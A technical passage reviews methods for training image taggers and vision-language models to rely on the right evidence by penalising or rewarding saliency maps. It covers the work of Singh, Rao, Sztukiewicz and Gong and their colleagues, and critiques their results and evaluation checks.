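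The accuracy is better evidence than the gradients. Training used only ten shades, so a network could satisfy the penalty by being insensitive to small changes around each shade, yet still respond differently to each of the ten and use the square to identify the digit. The test accuracy rules this out because the test squares had random shades.

Ordinary validation can't set the strength of the penalty, λ. If the validation pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures, the network that relies on it most may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal.

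The penalty requires someone to know about the shortcut. When no one does, researchers can train a series of networks and penalise each one wherever its predecessors had large gradients. On the digits, the second network ignored the squares, although later ones sometimes used them again. An expert still has to choose among the networks.

### Separating skis from skiers

Singh and colleagues worked with multi-label taggers and had no boxes or masks. They first looked for tags that depend on another tag. For a tag b and a possible context z, they computed

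bias(b, z) = (average probability of b in pictures with b and z) / (average probability of b in pictures with b but not z)

If "skis" has an average probability of 0.80 when a person is present and 0.35 when nobody is, the ratio is about 2.3. For each tag, the researchers considered contexts present in at least 20% of the tag's pictures and chose the one with the highest ratio. They kept the 20 most biased pairs in COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels surroundings such as road and snow. With people as the context, the ratio was 2.28 for skis, 7.36 for skateboards, and 339 for baseball gloves.

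The largest ratios are unstable because they are based on very few pictures. COCO-Stuff has only 19 training pictures of a baseball glove without a person, and Singh and colleagues computed the ratios on a fifth of the training set, which would include about four of them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the study with their own code and got a ratio of 31 for the same pair. Still, 18 of their 20 most biased tags matched the original list.

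Singh and colleagues then trained the network to keep the class activation maps of the two tags apart. For every training picture that contains both, the loss includes

L_O = Σ_p M_b(p) · M_c(p)

where M_b and M_c are the maps for the tag and its context. This is an overlap between two maps, so lower is better. The trouble is that the maps can also separate by drifting off their objects. To discourage this, the researchers added a term that compares each map with the one from an ordinary network trained beforehand:

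L_R = Σ_p |M_b,old(p) − M_b(p)| + |M_c,old(p) − M_c(p)|

A small example shows how the two terms compete. Suppose the map for "person" has 0.9 on the rider and 0.1 on the board, and stays there. The old map for "skateboard" has 0.6 on the rider and 0.4 on the board. The last three columns give L_O plus L_R times a weight:

| New "skateboard" map | L_O | L_R | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.6 |
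|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | **0.58** |
| All on the board | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.22 | **0.46** | 0.82 |
| All on the sky | 0 | 2.0 | **0.20** | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The best map is on the sky when the added term has a small weight, and it is the old map, still mostly on the rider, when the weight is large. Only the weight in between moves the map to the board. The added term can't do better because it contains no information about where the board is. It pulls the map towards the old one, which the researchers distrust.

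Kim and colleagues had this problem. With the published weight, their maps drifted far from the objects, and average precision on images without the usual context rose only from 23.9% to 24.6%. They got their best result, 26.9%, with a weight ten times as large.

### With and without the usual context

These are the average precisions for the 20 biased tags, in per cent, from both studies:

| Training | Without context, original | Without context, repeat | With context, original | With context, repeat |
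|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Separated maps | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Tenfold weight on pictures without context | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |

Separating the maps helps when the object appears without its usual context and hurts when both are present. Both effects also appeared in the repeat. In the original results, four tags (cup, spoon, potted plant and remote) account for more than two-thirds of the total decline. Cups stand on tables and spoons lie in bowls, so some overlap between the maps is reasonable. For skis with a person, average precision fell only from 91.5% to 91.3%.

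Singh and colleagues concluded that the pixels around the context also carry useful information, and designed a second method that does not constrain the maps. It divides the features in the network's last layer into two halves. When a biased object appears without its context, training updates only the weights for the first half and replaces the second half's features with their recent average. These pictures also count for more in training. For all other pictures, and when the finished tagger runs, both halves work normally.

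This raised the average precision for skis without a person from 2.8% to 27.0%, compared with 7.0% for separated maps. For skateboards it rose from 14.8% to 34.4%, compared with 22.6%. Maps are also better evidence about this tagger because it was not trained on them. When the researchers made a separate map for each half, the first highlighted the object and the second highlighted the context. Kim and colleagues saw the same.

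In the repeat, splitting the features also helped with clothing attributes, but it slightly lowered average precision on a collection of animal pictures, where the original study had found a small gain. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training on pictures that lack context when those pictures were not given extra weight.

The test pictures are also scarce. Only nine show skis without a person, so recognising one more of them would change the share of skis found by 11 percentage points. Singh and colleagues also tested on UnRel, a collection of pictures of objects in odd situations, where separated maps raised average precision over three tags from 42.0% to 45.3% and split features raised it to 52.1%. Separated maps brought a similar gain in the repeat, but the results varied by tag, with cars improving by 2 points, buses getting 4 points worse, and skateboards improving by 14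 points on just 12 pictures.

Kim and colleagues also compared the maps of an ordinary network with those of a network trained to separate its maps, choosing pictures where only the second network succeeded. The two networks' maps looked quite similar, so someone inspecting them would probably have missed the improvement.

### Training with bounding boxes

Boxes solve the problem of drifting maps, because the training target now says where the object is. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained multi-label classifiers on PASCAL VOC and COCO with a loss of this form:

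loss = classification loss + λ · localisation loss

Of the four localisation losses compared, one is the negative of the map's mass inside the box. Another, the L1 loss, measures the distance between the map and a filled-in box, so it rewards a map that covers the whole box evenly. The first loss gave the best scores for mass inside the box, and the L1 loss gave the best IoU. Each did best on the measure most like its own target, so a ranking of these taggers by overlap partly reflects which loss was used to train them.

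Boxes for only 25 training pictures were also enough to raise the mass inside the box by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score for the tags fell by 0.3. The tagger may have switched to equally good evidence on the objects, or its maps may have changed much more than its behaviour. Testing on ordinary pictures can't show which happened, because the usual context is present in them too. Rao and colleagues also use context to explain the general trade-off they found between overlap and accuracy, since a tagger that stops using context loses helpful information.

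Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% barely affected results with the mass-based loss but made results with the L1 loss clearly worse. Training with the mass-based loss also produced maps that fell more on the object and less on the background inside the box.

Stronger evidence of a change in behaviour comes from the fully biased version of Waterbirds, where every training bird is on its usual background. Rao and colleagues used boxes for 1% of the training pictures and averaged four runs:

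| Training | Waterbirds on land | All birds | Hardest backgrounds | All backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Mass inside the region | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

The last two columns come from a reversed task, in which the network had to name the background and training rewarded saliency outside the bird's box. Accuracy improved in both tasks, so the boxes steered the network towards whichever evidence the researchers chose. The improvement is hard to explain by a change in the maps alone. But the guided network still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land, compared with 50% for random guessing.

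### Fairness training and saliency on neckties

Sztukiewicz and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They applied several methods for reducing bias, none of which trains on saliency maps, and checked whether saliency fell in a region that should not matter. Their networks judged whether people in CelebA portraits were smiling, after training on data in which smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. The test set had no such correlation. The fairness score, equalised odds, compares people with and without neckties:

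max(|difference in true positive rates|, |difference in false positive rates|)

A score of zero means the network is perfectly fair by this measure. If the network recognises 90% of smiles on people with neckties and 70% on people without, and the false positive rates differ by 5 points, the score is 0.20.

Fine-tuning the network for fairness with an adversary (a second model that tries to recover the protected attribute) gave the best fairness scores and also reduced saliency in the necktie region. Removing the network's internal representation of neckties also reduced saliency, and it improved fairness even though that was not its objective. Sztukiewicz and colleagues report the same conclusions for hats and for maps made with integrated gradients, and describe the relationship as bidirectional.

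Changes in the saliency maps are only loosely linked to changes in the fairness score. Adjusting the decision threshold can change who receives a tag, and therefore the fairness score, but it doesn't change the maps because the network stays the same. In the average maps, the methods that remove the necktie representation changed the necktie region most, yet the adversarial method had the best fairness score. An investigator therefore can't use the size of the change in the map to determine which tagger is fairest.

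One of their measures can also be misleading when saliency values are negative. It subtracts the new values in the region from the old ones and counts a positive average as an improvement. For smiling people with neckties, the original network had strongly negative values on the necktie, so the necktie counted against a smile. If the average value goes from −0.3 to 0, the network relies less on the necktie, but the result is −0.3, which counts as a failure unless the researchers take absolute values first.

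### Saliency as a reward

Saliency-R1, from Gong and colleagues, applies the idea to generative vision-language models. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer. Its reward has three parts: one point for a correct answer, one point for the required format, and the share of saliency mass inside a box around the relevant part of the picture. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

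The map has to show how the picture influenced the answer through the reasoning. Gong and colleagues therefore multiply two tables of attention weights, one from image patches to reasoning words and one from reasoning words to answer words:

A(image → answer) = A(image → reasoning) · A(reasoning → answer)

They replace the ordinary attention weights in their token-level maps with the result and add up the maps for all the answer words.

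The researchers first trained the model on about 273,000 worked examples, then applied the reward to 8,080 questions with answers and boxes. On test questions from the same collection, the 7-billion-parameter version changed as follows:

| Model | Mass inside the box | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| After the worked examples | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Also rewarded for answers and format | 25.3% | 32.6% |
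| Also rewarded for saliency | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the rise in saliency mass inside the box came before training rewarded saliency. The last step, which does reward it, adds about 5 points, but this gain is measured on the same kind of map used to compute the reward. These maps leave out influence that passes through the feed-forward blocks, so training could move the background's influence there, where the reward doesn't measure it. The responses also became shorter, which may explain some of the gain, because Gong and colleagues say that long, repetitive reasoning spreads the map over irrelevant regions.

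They also ran ten benchmarks that score answers and use no boxes. On the nine that use percentages, the average was 68.6% with the saliency reward and 67.1% with the same training without it. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, where the model has to find the odd one out among similar objects. Without that benchmark, the average gain is about 0.8 points.

A version trained with only the saliency reward averaged 68.0%, up from 66.0% after the worked examples, although this stage of training gave it no feedback on whether its answers were right. Rewarding the maps evidently changed the model's answers as well.

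The full model also beat the original Qwen2.5-VL on medical pictures (75.4% vs. 73.1%) and on questions that require several regions of a picture (56.9% vs. 42.2%). These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the saliency reward, because the original model had none of the extra training.

Gong and colleagues also added noise, at two levels, to either the relevant region or the background. They report that Saliency-R1 lost more accuracy than the original model when the noise was in the relevant region and less when it was in the background, as expected if it relies less on the background. Their figures support only the first claim. At both levels of background noise, Saliency-R1 lost at least as many percentage points as the original model.

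### Checking a tagger after this kind of training

Accuracy in unusual contexts is the most direct check, provided there are enough pictures. For "skateboard", an investigator needs pictures of skateboards without people, to see whether the tagger misses the boards, and pictures of people without skateboards, to see whether it applies the tag anyway. A few hundred of each would be far more informative than the 24 test pictures in COCO-Stuff that show a skateboard without a person.

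Perturbation tests can show whether the tagger still depends on the context in an ordinary picture. In the example at the start, covering the rider lowers the score by 0.8 before training. After training, covering the rider still lowers the score by 0.8 if only the map changed, but has no effect if the tagger stopped using the rider as evidence. The test is independent only if the covered pictures don't resemble the training pictures. Masking people is therefore not an independent test of Burns and colleagues' Equalizer, which was trained on pictures with people masked.

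New maps are useful if they come from a different method than the one used in training. An occlusion map is a good choice after training on class activation maps or gradients, because it uses neither. Rao and colleagues found that training on maps from a late layer also improved the maps at the input. This is encouraging, but both sets of maps came from the same method.

It also helps to train a second copy of the tagger for the same time on the same pictures, but with the boxes shuffled between pictures. If both copies improve equally on skateboards without riders, the boxes did not cause the improvement.
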